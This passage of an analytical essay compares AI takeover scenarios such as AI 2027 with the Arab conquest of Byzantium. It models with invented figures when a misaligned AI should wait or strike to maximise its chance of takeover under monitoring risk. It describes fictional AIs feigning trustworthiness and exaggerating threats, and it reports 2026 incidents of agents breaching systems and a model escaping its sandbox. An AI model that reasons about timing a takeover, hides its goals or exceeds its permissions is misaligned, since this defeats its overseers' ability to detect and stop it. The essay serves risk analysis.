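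| The Sable story | Ordinary, but without basic protections | The AI itself, helped by long-standing unpreparedness | The book's "eventual global pandemic has multiple waves", as AI in Context puts it |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No earlier crisis required | Competition and growing dependence on AI | The risk could come from "the natural evolution of current trends and incentives" |
| *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* | No earlier crisis required | Disruption caused by widespread use of AI | Disruption "gradually weakens systemic resilience" |
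| Forethought | Can be an established democracy | Leaders who replace people with loyal AI | A coup could occur "even in established democracies" |

None of these scenarios relies on humanity already being weakened by unrelated events. Their writers evidently don't think such weakness is necessary, but it could still matter. A government already at war, for example, might be quicker to give an AI control of its weapons and slower to investigate a warning. A writer who wants to show that AI is dangerous has good reason to leave out an unrelated war, because readers could blame the takeover on the war.

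These scenarios are not based on the Arab conquests, so any comparison with the 630s is an inference. The largest difference is that Medina had no part in weakening the empires. An AI might cause the crisis it exploits, as Sable does with its pandemic, or exaggerate a threat, as Agent-5 does when it tells American commanders about terrifying new Chinese weapons. Evidence about how often healthy states survived invasion would therefore be little help in predicting whether they would survive an attacker that could weaken them first.

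The cases also differ in which side is gaining strength. Byzantium was rebuilding its control of Syria in 634, and the Arabs might have faced stronger garrisons if they had waited. In *AI 2027*, the AIs improve much faster than the people who oversee them. Under Van Evera's theory of windows, the AIs would have a reason to wait, and the humans, who are losing ground, would have a reason to act soon, while they can still shut the system down.

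But an AI's position might sometimes weaken over time. If researchers learned to detect hidden goals faster than AI systems learned to hide them, a misaligned system could expect its chances of taking over to get worse, which would give it a reason to act quickly.

### Should an AI wait or act early?

In *AI 2027*, the AIs mostly wait. Agent-4 does not try to escape from its data centre, because OpenBrain will give it more responsibility as long as it seems trustworthy. Agent-5 could plausibly launch an open coup in December 2027, but people could probably still "pull the plug", so it gradually makes itself useful to officials instead. Consensus-1 waits even longer, because every month of delay gives it more factories and robots.

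Chinese leaders in the scenario face the same choice when they plan to steal one of OpenBrain's models, because they may get only one chance. If they steal Agent-1 now, they will miss the better models that come later, but if they wait, OpenBrain may improve its security. They eventually steal Agent-2.

The competing conquerors in Kokotajlo's earlier essay faced the risk that a rival would succeed first. An AI might also face the risk that people will discover its plans or replace it with a newer model. The figures below are invented and show the AI's overall chance of success if it decides in advance how long to wait, for three levels of monthly risk that someone stops or replaces it before it acts.

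| Months waited | Chance that an attempt then succeeds | Overall chance with no monthly risk | With 2% monthly risk | With 10% monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 44% | 27% |
| 12 | 80% | 80% | 63% | 23% |
| 18 | 95% | 95% | 66% | 14% |
| 24 | 99% | 99% | 61% | 8% |

If *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds after *t* months and *h* is the monthly risk, the overall chance is:

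*s* × (1 − *h*)ᵗ

Of the waiting times in the table, the best for an AI that faces no risk is the full two years. The best is eighteen months if the monthly risk is 2%, and six months if it is 10%. Waiting longer helps as long as the AI's chance of success grows proportionally faster than the risk reduces it.

Consensus-1 faces almost no risk, because it has no rival and people can no longer stop it. Replacement is a greater threat to Agent-4, but it reduces that threat by designing a successor that will protect it. The usual argument that an AI must act before a newer model replaces it therefore depends on whether the AI can influence the newer model's goals.

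Closer monitoring in this example makes the AI act earlier, but it also cuts its best overall chance of success from 99% to about 27%. An AI that acts after six months fails half the time, and people could learn from a failed attempt. They would still be in danger if they built another system with the same flaw. If three systems in a row each had an independent 27% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 60%.

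The calculation assumes that the AI knows these probabilities and values only a successful takeover. A real system might misjudge its chances, as many human attackers have, or accept a deal with the people who run it.

### Dependence that does not end

An empire at peace can refill its treasury and train new soldiers, but a society that depends on AI will not become less dependent just because time passes. People who stop doing a job gradually forget how to do it, and fewer newcomers learn it, so managing without AI may get harder each year. This is an inference from *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar arguments, and it could be wrong if governments keep enough people trained.

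Byzantium's use of Arab allies is a better comparison for AI takeover than its shortage of money. The allies knew the desert better than regular troops did, but many changed sides after Yarmouk. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain similarly puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity because no human is as good at it, and later uses Agent-4 to help monitor Agent-5, although the two are working together.

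Byzantium depended on its Arab allies only in some regions, so after losing Syria it still had officials, taxes and troops in Anatolia. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 advises most senior American officials, who would feel disabled without it, and its copies soon manage much of the economy. A government that discovered at that stage that Agent-5 was misaligned might have no comparable base from which to organise a recovery.

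Dependence alone does not create a risk of takeover. Modern cities have relied on electricity for over a century without that risk, because power stations have no goals. The scenarios also require AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, or institutions that no longer need people and so stop serving them. Researchers disagree about how likely either is, and evidence of growing dependence cannot settle the question.

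### Do people use warnings?

In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo gives people a clear warning and leads to an oversight committee, but OpenBrain then makes only a few quick fixes, which remove the warning signs without removing Agent-4's goals. Earlier false alarms about AI disasters make people less willing to believe new warnings. A warning therefore helps only if the right people hear it, believe it and fix the cause.

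Byzantium also had a warning, when Muslim forces attacked at Mu'ta in 629. The Byzantine side won, and the government may have concluded from this that its existing defences were good enough.

The warnings of 2026 were more public. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites Reuters for this figure and reports that Australia later accused an OpenAI agent of breaching a government health data portal. These were unauthorised actions against real organisations, but VOA does not describe them as attempts to take control of a company or country. They are weak evidence that any system had a long-term plan to do so.

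In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after one of its unreleased models escaped its sandbox, a restricted environment for running AI safely. In September, another research model gained limited internet access without permission, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again.

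The second pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI used teams of AI agents to test its defences, fixed the weaknesses they found and resumed training on 1 October. In late October, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

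The same article describes a separate review in which METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several more vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

These pauses are good evidence that a leading company can still stop its own training and will sometimes do so even when it sets the company back. In *AI 2027*, that ability persuades Agent-5 to wait. But the repairs OpenAI described mainly improved security and monitoring, which limit what an agent can do. They do not show whether the next model will try to get around its limits, and a model waiting for a better opportunity might cause no incidents.

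How much a company loses by pausing also depends on how close its rivals are. If rivals kept working at the same speed, an 11-day pause would use up a little under a fifth of OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent, but more than a third of the one-month lead in the AI Futures Project's newer scenario. By September 2027 in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every week, so an 11-day pause would lose it more than a year and a half of progress. A company's willingness to pause in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it would pause when AI research is moving that fast.

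### Can rivals warn each other?

A company would find it easier to pause if its rivals paused too. In the scenario *AI 2027*, China proposes a mutual pause, but OpenBrain's leaders refuse, asking the president why they should stop when they are winning. In reality, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry described a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting incidents.

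The channel could help if an AI agent in one country attacked computers in the other and someone had to explain quickly that it was an accident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist whom VOA interviewed, thinks both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. With a threshold that high, the two sides might never discuss the smaller incidents that could reveal a dangerous system early.

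US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that President Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. OpenBrain's leaders reasoned similarly, although Trump was not responding to evidence that a particular system was misaligned.

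A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Xi also called for AI to remain under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

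If both countries kept that promise, it would address one step in *AI 2027*, where commanders agree to take humans out of the loop because they fear the other side's weapons. But a human who approves whatever an AI recommends would not be much of a safeguard. In the scenario, officials still have to approve high-level decisions, and they almost always follow Agent-5's advice.

The leaders left most of the details open. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards but "didn't get into definitions", according to the Romanian report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, which quotes him in translation. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared on 20 November. Four days earlier, the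 US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.
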